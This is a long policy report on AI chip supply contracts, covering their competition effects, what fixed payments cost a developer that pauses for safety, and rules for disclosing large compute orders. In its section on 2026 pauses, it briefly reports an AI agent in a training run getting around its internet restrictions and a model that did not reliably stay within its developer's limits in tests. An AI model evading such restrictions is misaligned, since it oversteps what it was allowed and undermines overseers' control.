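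(3/4 − *d*) × *d* + (1/4 + *d*) × 1/4 = 1/16 + *d* − *d*².

This is highest when *d* is 1/2. The entrant then has to sell at 1/4, and the chance of entry falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

| Average result | No contract | Contract at 3/4 with damages of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of entry | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Buyer's gain | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Established supplier's profit | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| Entrant's profit | 1/8 | 1/32 |
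| Total | 5/8 | 19/32 |

The damages transfer money from the entrant to the established supplier. They also waste resources whenever the entrant's cost is between 1/4 and 1/2, because the cheaper producer stays out. The buyer is no worse off, so its consent does not show that the contract is harmless.

A strict take-or-pay clause is even harsher than these damages. If a developer must pay the full 3/4 whether or not it takes the chip, a competing seller would have to offer its chip for free to win that order. A right to resell unused capacity reduces the penalty, because the developer can recover part of what it paid.

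### Where the example departs from the chip market

Several of the example's assumptions do not hold for AI chips, and the differences do not all point the same way.

The example has a single buyer that needs one unit, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic divide their orders among several chip makers, so a long contract with Nvidia closes off only part of their demand to its rivals. But a new chip maker must spend heavily on design before its first sale. It may need three large customers to cover that cost, and if contracts leave only two available, it will stay out of the market and those two will lose the alternative as well. *Exclusive Contracts with Cournot Competition* (2020) quotes the economist Michael Whinston, who argues for this reason that scale economies should be a central factual question in exclusivity cases.

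In the example, the parties also cannot change the contract later. If they could, and an entrant with a cost of 0.4 appeared, it could make the unit for 0.1 less than the established supplier, and all three could gain by reducing the damages and sharing the saving. *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract* (Spier and Whinston, 1995) shows that the harmful result disappears when the parties can renegotiate, but returns when investment is also possible and the entrant has some market power. Chip makers invest heavily before delivery, so an assessor should not dismiss concerns about a large exit payment just because the parties could renegotiate it.

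The chip market probably differs most from the example in being short of supply. In the example, the established supplier can always serve the buyer, and the entrant has no other customer. In late 2026, a chip maker with a working accelerator can usually find buyers but may struggle to get wafers and memory. Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments to its own suppliers could therefore restrict a challenger more than its contracts with developers do. The net foreclosure rate also applies to these commitments. An authority would compare the capacity Nvidia has reserved with what it uses, and subtract capacity that exists only because Nvidia paid for it. If chip supply catches up with demand, the contracts with developers will become the greater concern.

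### Advance orders that help a new supplier

A large order can also create competition by giving a new supplier the money to start. Suppose the entrant in the example must spend 3/20 on development before it learns its production cost. Even if no contract blocked it, it would expect to earn only 1/8 before that expense, so it would lose 1/40 on average and stay out. The buyer would then have only one supplier, pay 1 and gain nothing. If the buyer advanced the entrant slightly more than 1/40, the entrant would develop its chip, and the buyer's average gain would rise to nearly 1/4.

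OpenAI's order and loan gave Cerebras this kind of help, but the contract also limits Cerebras's dealings with some of OpenAI's competitors. The order increases competition among chip makers, while the restriction may reduce competition among developers. An authority should judge the two separately and ask whether OpenAI would have financed Cerebras without the restriction. Some protection may be reasonable, because a developer that pays for a startup's first production line does not want a competitor to take the output. A restriction that ends when the startup has delivered the financed capacity would provide that protection, so extending it to all later products would go further than necessary.

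AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta raise a similar question, since competing chip makers have to match the value of the shares. But AMD is the challenger, and its deals give buyers an alternative to Nvidia, the largest supplier. The same warrants from Nvidia would be more worrying, because a smaller chip maker might not be able to match them.

### Steps in a competition inquiry

1. **Define the market.** Ask whether a company that controlled every source of the product could profitably raise its price by about 5 percent for a year. HBM probably passes, because an accelerator designed for it cannot simply use ordinary memory. The makers can move wafers between the two, however, so an inquiry should count capacity that could switch to HBM quickly.
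2. **Measure the share and the duration.** Count only binding commitments and subtract what the buyer already used. Long contracts are not unlawful in themselves. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the US Supreme Court upheld a 20-year exclusive coal contract that covered less than 1 percent of the market.
3. **Look for exclusivity.** Some contracts name the competitors that a supplier may not serve or, like Nvidia's agreement for the Ohio campus, reserve a site for one supplier. Exit payments, options on future capacity and shares that vest with purchases can have a similar effect without mentioning competitors.
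4. **Weigh the efficiencies.** An assured supply lowers the buyer's costs, and an assured customer lets the supplier build. The parties should explain why a shorter or less restrictive contract would not achieve the same result.
5. **Choose a remedy.** It should remove the harmful term and leave the useful supply in place.

The remedy depends on the harmful term. An authority could strike out or shorten an exclusivity clause, or cap a large exit payment at the loss the supplier cannot avoid. A stronger remedy is to ban exit payments. *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers* (Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser, 2017) models a supplier with many small customers that uses break-up fees to keep out even a much more efficient entrant. In the model, banning the fees helps consumers. This result fits businesses that rent small amounts of cloud computing better than it fits OpenAI,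 whose order can determine whether a chip maker survives. A ban on exit payments in large chip contracts could also leave suppliers unwilling to build.

If a developer reserves capacity and leaves it idle, the authority could require the developer to release it by a set date or allow its resale. This would address overbuying without requiring a court to decide how much compute a developer needs. Contracts are easier to correct than mergers, as Krattenmaker and Salop point out, so an authority can act on one term and review the result later.

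### What authorities have found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report in January 2025 on three partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers: Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. By then the partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and each cloud provider also developed its own AI models, as an FTC staff post noted. The staff had used the commission's power to demand internal documents.

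The cloud providers had obtained shares of revenue and equity, along with some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend large sums on their investors' cloud services, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*. Swift, Vasant and Miller (2025) reported in *Microsoft, Google, Amazon tie-ups with AI firms raise regulatory concerns, FTC says* that FTC staff had warned the partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing resources and make it expensive for a developer to change cloud provider.

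These possible harms come from a market study, which does not decide whether anyone broke the law. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) records that two of the commissioners supported only part of the study. Ferguson became the commission's chairman days later. By August 2025 the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) considered the report's significance uncertain because the new administration was emphasising American dominance in AI. The report is still a useful guide to which clauses to request, but OpenAI and Anthropic now have many more suppliers than they did when it was written.

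Europe's case against Intel is a closer precedent for a chip maker that discourages its customers from buying from competitors. In 2023 the European Commission fined Intel €376 million for paying HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay, cancel or restrict computers with AMD processors. The EU's General Court upheld the finding in December 2025 but reduced the fine to about €237 million. The Commission had lost a much larger part of the case, about rebates for customers that bought nearly all their processors from Intel, because it had not properly shown that the rebates could shut out an equally efficient competitor. Payments to keep a competing product off the market are easier to condemn, but an authority that challenged purchase-linked warrants in Europe would probably need the same kind of evidence that the rebate case required.

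In 2020, China's market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox on condition that Nvidia keep supplying China on fair terms and not force customers to buy the two companies' products together. In September 2025, in a case over those conditions, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law. US export controls limited what Nvidia could sell in China, so the dispute is weak evidence about how an ordinary purchase commitment affects competitors.

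Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not grown into control. The decision left open whether a particular supply term might break other competition rules. Merger review is poorly suited to most chip deals, because a developer can become dependent on a supplier without either gaining control of the other.

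### How smaller buyers fare

Smaller buyers have had the most trouble with memory, where shortages and prices are easiest to observe. TechRadar reports that Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 2027 is sold out. AMD's Lisa Su visited Samsung to discuss HBM, and Tom's Hardware quotes her as saying it is important "to plan three to five years ahead with our partners". A startup that raises money for 18 months at a time cannot plan that far ahead. According to Clubic, Framework, a small laptop maker, raised its memory prices by 50 percent, and Valve's handheld game console sold out worldwide. These companies buy a different kind of memory than AI developers do, but they compete for the same wafers.

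Most small AI developers rent accelerators, so during the shortage they face higher rents, long minimum terms or waiting lists. They may get capacity if a larger customer has reserved too much and can sublet it. An inquiry into smaller developers' access should compare rents, minimum terms and waiting times by customer size, and check whether large customers' contracts allow subletting.

University researchers were short of computing power before the memory letters. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, and about two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower. The survey is small and predates the current shortage, so it is not evidence of how OpenAI's or Nvidia's deals affected universities. The paper also shows that careful engineering can cut the computing needed to train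 a model by more than half. Khandelwal's team could train a model with about a billion parameters on four GPUs in 18 days, where the original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. But that takes six times as long, and it does not bring the largest models within a university's reach.

Some governments buy capacity for researchers. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia accelerators, little more than 1 percent of what a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's older racks could hold. Public buyers order from the same manufacturers as everyone else, and a government that wants research capacity in 2029 may already need to reserve it.

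## Counting what a commitment costs when a developer pauses

A developer that reserves chips years ahead cannot know whether its next model will be dangerous. If the developer stops work on a model because it is dangerous, it must still make most of the chip payments. Large commitments may therefore make a developer less willing to stop training or delay a release.

### The argument, premise by premise

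The argument has five premises.

1. The payments continue during a pause. In September 2026 Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion with six partners, and about 80 percent of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.
2. A pause reduces income. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue, as Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported.
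3. The developer cannot find another paying use for all the idle chips.
4. The loss is large enough to endanger the company. Anthropic charges customers mostly by usage while many of its costs are fixed, so slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.
5. The people who decide on a pause take that loss into account.

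Anthropic's disclosures support the premises about payments and income. Most objections are to the claims that the chips would stand idle and that the loss would be dangerous.

A fixed contract makes a pause less attractive because the developer loses the chance to save rent by pausing. An economist might also object that rent owed either way should not affect the decision, but the comparison here is with a flexible contract, under which the rent would not be owed during a pause. Suppose a pause costs $1 billion a month in lost sales and idles chips that rent for $1.4 billion a month. If the developer could stop paying rent, pausing would leave it $0.4 billion a month better off. With a fixed contract, pausing leaves it $1 billion a month worse off, and it may run short of cash.

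### A monthly estimate for one lease

Anthropic's five-year TPU lease, which Broadcom supports with a loan, costs $125.2 billion before interest. If the payments are equal, that is $2.09 billion a month. Anthropic pays quarterly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, so each payment would be about $6.3 billion.

An assessor should check the payment schedule, because the capacity only starts to arrive in 2027 and early payments may be smaller. If Anthropic paid 10 percent of the total in the first year and 30 percent in the fifth, the monthly rent would rise from $1.04 billion to $3.13 billion. A pause of the same length would then cost three times as much in the last year as in the first.

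The cost also depends on the share of chips that a pause would leave idle. For the first half of 2026, Downing estimates that at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers and at least 66 percent to research and internal use. If two thirds of the leased capacity served research and all of it stood idle, Anthropic would pay about $1.4 billion a month for unused chips. That is near the upper limit for a research pause, because internal use includes work that would continue, such as coding with Claude, which wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

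Let *M* be the monthly rent, *i* the share of capacity that stands idle and *r* the share of the idle chips' rent that the developer recovers by reselling them. Then

monthly cost of idle capacity = *M* × *i* × (1 − *r*).

The table assumes even payments and a resale price 35 percent below Anthropic's own rent.

| Capacity the pause frees | Nothing resold | Half resold | All resold |
|---|---|---|---|
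| Two thirds (all research and internal use) | $1.39 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.49 billion |
| One third (half of that use) | $0.70 billion | $0.47 billion | $0.24 billion |
| One tenth (some training runs) | $0.21 billion | $0.14 billion | $0.07 billion |

### Other work for the idle chips

The quickest use for idle training chips is serving customers. Anthropic calls its compute a "single, shared resource" and has more customer demand than it can supply, according to Downing. Its software also spreads work across different makes of chip, as described in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. A partial pause in training could therefore increase sales for a while.

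A complete pause would free more capacity than Anthropic could easily sell. Moving all the research compute to serving customers would give them about 3.4 times as much capacity as they have now. Customers are unlikely to want that much more of the same models at the same price, and demand would weaken as competitors released better ones.

Safety research could use some of the rest. Wang and Soni reported that in a sample week in July, safety took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for research. Doubling that would occupy only another 6 percent of the research chips, and safety teams would need many more experiments ready to run before they could use most of the chips.

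### Reselling or returning capacity

In October 2026 a developer with spare chips could probably have resold them at a profit. The one-year rental price of Nvidia's H100, an older GPU, had risen 60 percent in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

The rental market then weakened. In late November SpaceX cut the rent for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips by as much as 35 percent, according to a SemiAnalysis note cited in *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026). In December The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described startups that had rented more servers than they needed. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力*, a Chinese-language account of that report, adds that rents on multi-year contracts had fallen sharply, although rental price indexes stayed fairly stable. One broker had expected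 developers to rent out their clusters between training runs. A developer that pauses could do the same if its contract allows subletting, but TPUs suit fewer tenants than Nvidia's chips do.

Reselling computing capacity would raise the least money if several developers paused together, because they would all be looking for customers at once. If one developer pauses alone, the most likely customer for a very large cluster is a competitor that is still training. The paused developer would then recover its rent by supplying compute for work that it may consider too dangerous to do itself. This is less of a problem if the danger comes from a fault in one model than if it comes from training at that scale.

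A developer can also decline capacity it has not yet committed to buy. Mint reports that, besides its $900.9 billion of obligations, Anthropic has arrangements worth $150 billion to $175 billion without fixed dollar commitments. Some of these may be options that Anthropic could let lapse.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX offer another way out of a commitment. In September, agreements worth up to $84.5 billion were largely cancellable on 90 days' notice, CNA reported, though this may not apply to capacity added since. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, Anthropic would pay about $9.3 billion during the notice period if it cancelled everything.

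Parekh reported on 30 November that Anthropic had handed chips back to SpaceX, which suggests that Anthropic can use its exit rights in practice. But an exit right that requires 90 days' notice saves no money in a pause of a few weeks. After a longer pause, a developer that gave up its chips might have to wait for new ones.

### Whether a rich developer can simply pay

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, or about $5.9 billion a month. If all of that paid for compute and two thirds of the compute sat idle, Anthropic would waste $3.9 billion a month, or about $24 billion over six months. Anthropic expected to have more than $200 billion in cash after its listing, so six months of idle research chips would use about 11 percent of its cash.

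The cost of a pause will rise. About half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint. Excluding the first year, payments average about $9.7 billion a month from October 2027 through 2030. Idling two thirds of the computing power would waste $6.5 billion a month, and Anthropic will have spent some of its cash by then. A long pause could also raise the interest rate on Broadcom's loan, which goes up if Anthropic misses revenue conditions.

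OpenAI may have less money to spare. According to World Journal, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had trouble with its latest funding round even after lowering the target from $30 billion to $20 billion. OpenAI does not publish its accounts, so outsiders cannot estimate how long it could pay for idle chips.

Competition may discourage a developer from pausing even if it could cancel every contract. Anthropic told investors that it has to divide limited funds between compute, staff and safety. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, and it expects to lose to competitors if it fails to automate its own research.

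Fixed payments add to that pressure, but they look like a minor obstacle to a pause of a few weeks for a company with Anthropic's cash. They could be a serious obstacle to a pause of six months or more in 2029, especially if other developers had paused too and nobody wanted the spare chips.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026 while bound by large commitments. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* that OpenAI stopped some training in August over security concerns. The pause covered part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

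OpenAI paused again in September, after an AI agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The company said it would stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in tests.

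Anthropic's pause was narrower. It disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

These cases show that a developer with large commitments can still pause. Neither company is known to have mentioned contract costs when it explained its decision, and their suppliers aren't known to have mentioned them either. This is weak evidence that the costs played no part, because a company has little reason to tell the public that they influenced a safety decision.

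The cases cannot show whether the pauses would have lasted longer under flexible contracts. The pauses also cost little compared with the stops critics worry about. For a developer with Anthropic's current bills, a two-week pause that idled a tenth of its compute would waste about $270 million, less than 2 percent of its third-quarter revenue. Both companies also paused before most of the capacity they have ordered was due to arrive.

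Outsiders also cannot count the times a developer considered a pause and carried on. Wang and Soni noted that Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. Fixed payments could help explain the release, but so could competition or a judgement that the model was safe. Board papers that listed the costs of a pause before the decision would be much better evidence.

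### Contract terms that make a pause cheaper

A developer can negotiate for several terms that would reduce the cost of stopping.

| Term | What it does | What the supplier will worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral right | Moves capacity and payments to a later date | Older chips earn less |
| Resale right | Lets the developer sublet idle capacity | Unknown tenants, and competition for its own sales |
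| Safety-stop clause | Suspends or reduces payments when the developer halts training over a safety problem | A developer with weak sales could claim a safety problem |
| Government-order clause | Does the same when an authority orders a halt | Losing income through no fault of its own |

Deferral would probably be the easiest to agree on, because the supplier keeps the whole order. If Anthropic deferred three months of rent on two thirds of its TPU lease, it would postpone about $4.2 billion. At 9 percent interest, a year's delay would cost about $376 million, far less than paying the full amount for idle chips. The supplier would also want a fee for the chips' loss of value.

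A safety-stop clause needs protection against misuse. The contract could require an outside evaluator to confirm the problem, oblige the developer to stop similar training on every other supplier's chips, and limit the relief to six months. If both sides expected a 5 percent chance each year of a three-month stop, the relief on two thirds of the TPU lease would cost the supplier about $209 million a year on average, less than 1 percent of the annual rent. The actual price would be higher, because lenders relied on rent that Anthropic cannot cancel when they financed the chips.

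A government order to pause is easier to verify than a safety problem. But clauses that excuse a party for events outside its control often still require it to pay, so the contract should cover payments explicitly. The same wording could decide what happens if lawmakers restrict data centres. World Journal suggests such restrictions could shrink or cancel some of the contracts.

Public accounts of Anthropic's main contracts mention no clause covering a safety stop or government order. According to CNA, Anthropic can cancel its Microsoft commitment only if Microsoft materially breaches the contract and fails to correct the breach, and neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases unless one defaults. The full contracts may contain more limited forms of relief. Under the disclosed terms, OpenAI can end its Cerebras contract over late delivery or poor service, so pausing its own work would not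 trigger that right.

Anthropic's commitment to Google may let it defer some spending during a pause without a special clause. Anthropic has until July 2033 to spend the full amount and must pay Google any shortfall. If Google measures the shortfall only at the end, Anthropic could use less during a pause and catch up later at no extra cost. If the measurement is annual, Anthropic would pay for most of the idle capacity within months. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon has similar terms, so an assessor should check how often each agreement measures the shortfall.

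A developer that has the right to defer rent could still default on its loan if the lender treats a halt in training as a failure to perform. The loan agreement should therefore say that a verified safety stop is not a default, and leave the paused months out of any revenue test.

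## Designing rules that make large orders visible

A government that orders a pause, or wants to confirm that a developer has paused, needs to know how much compute the developer has and how much more it is due to receive. A competition authority needs similar figures to measure reserved capacity. At present both depend heavily on what companies choose to announce. Compute governance, the use of rules about AI hardware to observe, allocate or limit AI development, offers several ways to require more disclosure. But most of the proposals cover chips that already exist, while developers sign contracts years before the chips are made.

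### Which properties of chips carry over to a contract

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. The table applies each to a contract for chips that have not been made yet.

| Property | Chips in a data centre | A contract for future chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large sites use a lot of power and need permits | Weak: outsiders may see a building project but not its customer |
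| Excludable | Whoever holds the chips can refuse to let others use them | Weak: there is nothing to switch off, though a government could forbid the sale |
| Quantifiable | Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed | Partial: the contract may give only gigawatts or dollars |
| Concentrated supply | A few companies make and host most advanced chips | Strong: the same few companies must accept the order |

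Concentration is therefore the best starting point for a rule about orders, but no single company in the supply chain can see all of them. TSMC knows how many wafers AMD has ordered but may not know which developer will use the chips. A cloud provider knows who its customer is but not what that customer has ordered elsewhere. The 2024 paper put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90 percent, but OpenAI now has agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras, so a rule that covered only Nvidia would miss much of what OpenAI has ordered.

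The paper has 19 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and other co-authors call suspicion about the OpenAI connection "healthy" and note that the group had examined many of the proposed mechanisms only briefly.

### Know-your-customer rules for compute providers

A know-your-customer rule requires a supplier to identify its customers and check or report large ones. Banks follow such rules to limit money laundering. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose a five-step version for companies that rent out large amounts of compute.

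1. The government sets a threshold, measured in the total number of calculations that a customer's compute can perform.
2. The provider works out from the chips and hours it sells whether a customer will cross the threshold.
3. Before that happens, the provider verifies the company, its directors and the people who own or control it. It also asks what the compute is for and who might sublet it.
4. The provider watches for changes in the contract or in use, and reports customers that fit a high-risk profile, such as those on a sanctions list.
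5. The government can require the provider to refuse service to customers of concern.

The provider does not have to read the customer's code or data, because it already bills by the chip-hour. It can estimate

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of use.

An accelerator in Nvidia's GB200 racks can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Running at 40 percent of that peak, 40,000 of them would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the US government used in 2023. One gigawatt of the same hardware, or 432,000 accelerators on the assumptions used earlier, would take less than three days. When a provider signs a gigawatt contract, it can therefore tell that the customer will cross the threshold. Egan and Heim point out that contracts often state the total compute at the start.

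But under their scheme, the government would not automatically learn of such a contract. The provider reports only customers with a high-risk profile and just keeps records on the rest. One suggested warning sign is a request for far more compute than today's leading models need, which might catch a large order from OpenAI. A rule meant to reveal large orders should instead require providers to report every contract above the threshold. It should also cover chip sales, because a developer that buys its own accelerators has no cloud provider to report it.

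Rules for reporting large orders could run into two problems seen in banking. Banks largely neglected their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Some customers also avoided the required reports on cash transactions above $10,000 a day by splitting their money into smaller amounts. A developer could split an order between cloud providers in the same way. Antitrust law may stop the providers from comparing their customer lists, so the government would have to combine the reports.

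### A registry of chips

A chip registry records who holds which advanced AI chips, and where. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version in which the maker registers each chip at the factory and a central database then logs its serial number, owners, declared use and transfers. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder is responsible, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). This gives each company a reason to check the next buyer.

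Inspectors would not have to check every chip. Suppose a data centre has registered 100,000 accelerators but has secretly moved 2 percent of them elsewhere. If inspectors choose 200 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98 percent.

This test cannot find chips that nobody registered. Sastry and colleagues think a secret factory for advanced chips is unlikely because such factories are so hard to build, and inspectors could check known factories' purchases of materials for signs of under-reporting.

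A registry is better for tracing stolen or smuggled chips than for revealing future orders, because its records begin when a chip leaves the production line. It would contain nothing about the accelerators that OpenAI expects in 2028. A government could have the supplier open a provisional entry when it accepts an order, then add serial numbers as it makes the chips. The entry would also need to name the final user, since the legal owner is often a cloud provider or a leasing company.

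Some proposals go further and would record how data centres use their chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simple log of each job's type, size and project, but warns that an operator could probably falsify it or make one large job look like several small ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends chips that confirm their own location, and limits on direct sales to small buyers, who would use the cloud instead. Fewer sites would be easier to track, but smaller developers would depend even more on the large cloud companies.

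### Reporting by developers

The US government tried to get information from developers directly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required them to notify the government of current and planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers also had to share the results of safety tests.

The order separately required companies that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. It defined a large cluster as one in a single data centre, with fast internal connections, that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. On GB200 hardware, that is about 40,000 accelerators, or 93 megawatts of site power on the same assumptions as before. A company with ten separate sites of 80 megawatts each would therefore not have to report any of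 them, despite having 800 megawatts in total.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules under the order. Companies would have had to report every quarter on training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including any they planned for the next six months. The department had not finalized the rules when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The proposal's six-month reporting window is short compared with the time between a chip order and its delivery. A cluster due in June 2028 would first have appeared in a report around the end of 2027, even if the developer had ordered it in 2025. The rule would have given warning of a training run but little chance to influence the supply of chips.

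### What the law covers in late 2026

No known federal rule has replaced the order's reporting duties. California's law on advanced AI, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers that have used or intend to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to report chip orders. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced chips to verify where the chips are. Export licences also give the government information about foreign sales, but not about an American developer's domestic orders.

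The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering plans. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will cross the Act's threshold, normally 10²⁵ operations. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate compute in advance. But signing a supply contract would rarely start the two-week period, because the contract does not specify which model will use the chips. Separate EU energy rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance each year. Those reports cover working sites and do not identify the AI developers that use the sites.

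China requires providers of public generative AI services to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments. It has no known general rule for reporting chip contracts, but officials can ask companies about their purchases directly. Reuters reported in August 2025 that officials had summoned Tencent, ByteDance and other companies to explain their purchases of Nvidia's H20 chips. Informal requests can be quick, but they set no fixed order size above which companies must report, and outsiders can't check how officials use the answers.

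### When the duty to report should begin

A rule could require a report when the parties sign a contract, when money changes hands, when chips ship or when the developer switches them on.

Reporting a deal at signing gives the most notice, but the contract may never take effect, as with Fermi's lease to TensorWave. A payment is stronger evidence of intent and leaves bank records, but its timing varies. Fermi's unnamed customer agreed to pay before it had finalised a lease, whereas OpenAI pays Cerebras for capacity that meets the delivery conditions. Shipment proves that the chips exist and lets a regulator record serial numbers. Switch-on leaves little doubt about capacity, but by then the developer has already spent the money and can start using the chips that day.

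OpenAI's contract with Cerebras shows how much the choice matters.

| Trigger | When a regulator would have learned | What it would have known | How certain the capacity was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | December 2025, or January 2026 with a 30-day deadline | 750 megawatts through 2028, and any option in the contract | OpenAI had to pay if Cerebras delivered, but Cerebras had no long-term promise of wafers |
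| Payment | January 2026, if the rule counted OpenAI's $1 billion loan | Money for construction and manufacturing, with no number of chips | Still unbuilt |
| Shipment | In stages from 2026 | Machines sent to each site, with Cerebras as their owner | The machines existed but might have to wait for power |
| Switch-on | In stages from 2026, with probably well under 250 megawatts running by the end of September | Working capacity | Nearly certain, but only for the part already running |

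The best rule would require a report when a contract is signed and updates to the same record at each later stage. It should also require notice of cancellations and long delays, so that dead contracts don't inflate the total. Letters of intent belong on a separate list, if the government collects them at all. A letter with a binding exclusivity clause should be an exception, because the clause can affect competitors before anyone places an order.

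### What securities filings revealed anyway

Under a rule requiring disclosure at signing, a regulator would have learned the Cerebras deal's headline capacity only about a month before the companies announced it in January 2026. The regulator would have learned the terms much earlier than it did, because the full price, the take-or-pay conditions and the lack of wafer commitments first appeared in the prospectus four months later. The late deliveries appeared in the third-quarter filing, after the delay had begun.

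Most of that detail came out because Cerebras went public. If it had stayed private, outsiders might still know only what the January announcement said. Even the prospectus left out facts that a regulator would want, including the names of the competitors that Cerebras is not allowed to serve.

Other deals show how uneven this source is. AMD and OpenAI announced their agreement the day after they signed it. OpenAI's letter to Rain AI, a much smaller deal between two private companies, took about four years to become public. How soon each deal became public depended on whether the companies were listed on a stock exchange and what investors needed to know, and had little to do with how much compute a developer would control.

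### Who should report

A duty to report large orders would be easy to administer if it fell on chip makers and cloud providers, because they are few and know their direct customers. But a chip maker that sells to a leasing company may not know the final user. Developers know all their own contracts, including options, but they have more reason than suppliers to understate their plans, and some may sign through a foreign subsidiary.

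A rule should require both the developer and the supplier to report each order under the same reference number. If OpenAI reported 750 megawatts and Cerebras reported 500, the regulator would know which contract to investigate. The developer's duty to report should cover its whole corporate group, wherever the chips are. Anthropic, for example, would have to report its agreement for 133 megawatts in Norway even if the Norwegian supplier had no duty to report to the United States.

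### Where to set the threshold

Megawatts of computing equipment are probably the best basis for a rule about large orders, with dollars as a second test for contracts that state no capacity. A threshold in computing operations suits a training run but works less well for a supply contract, because the number of operations depends on the precision of the calculations and on chips that the maker may not have designed yet. Dollars are easier to check, but the same sum can buy very different amounts of compute, as the price gap between Cerebras and Nvidia capacity shows.

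For GB200 hardware, a 100-megawatt threshold would be slightly higher than the old federal cluster threshold. At 22V Research's price for recent Nvidia systems, that capacity rents for about $1.6 billion a year. The rule would cover every OpenAI and Anthropic deal in this report with a stated capacity and exempt nearly all startups and universities.

To keep developers from splitting orders to stay below the threshold, the regulator should add up everything one developer orders within a year, across suppliers and sites. It should also review the threshold regularly, because better chips will deliver more computing power per megawatt and better algorithms will need less computing power for the same result.

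### How counts go wrong

Adding up announcements can overstate how much a developer has ordered. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's plans with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom totaled 26 gigawatts, including ten under a letter of intent with Nvidia. Public documents showed a binding order for only one gigawatt, with AMD.

The same project can also appear in several announcements. Fermi cited the 222 megawatts of its failed TensorWave lease twice, first for the lease and then for AMD's credit support (Fermi America, *Fermi Signs Credit Support Agreement with AMD and Announces Partnership*, 2026). Counting those megawatts twice and adding the unnamed customer's 600 megawatts gives 1,044 megawatts, although no lease was in effect.

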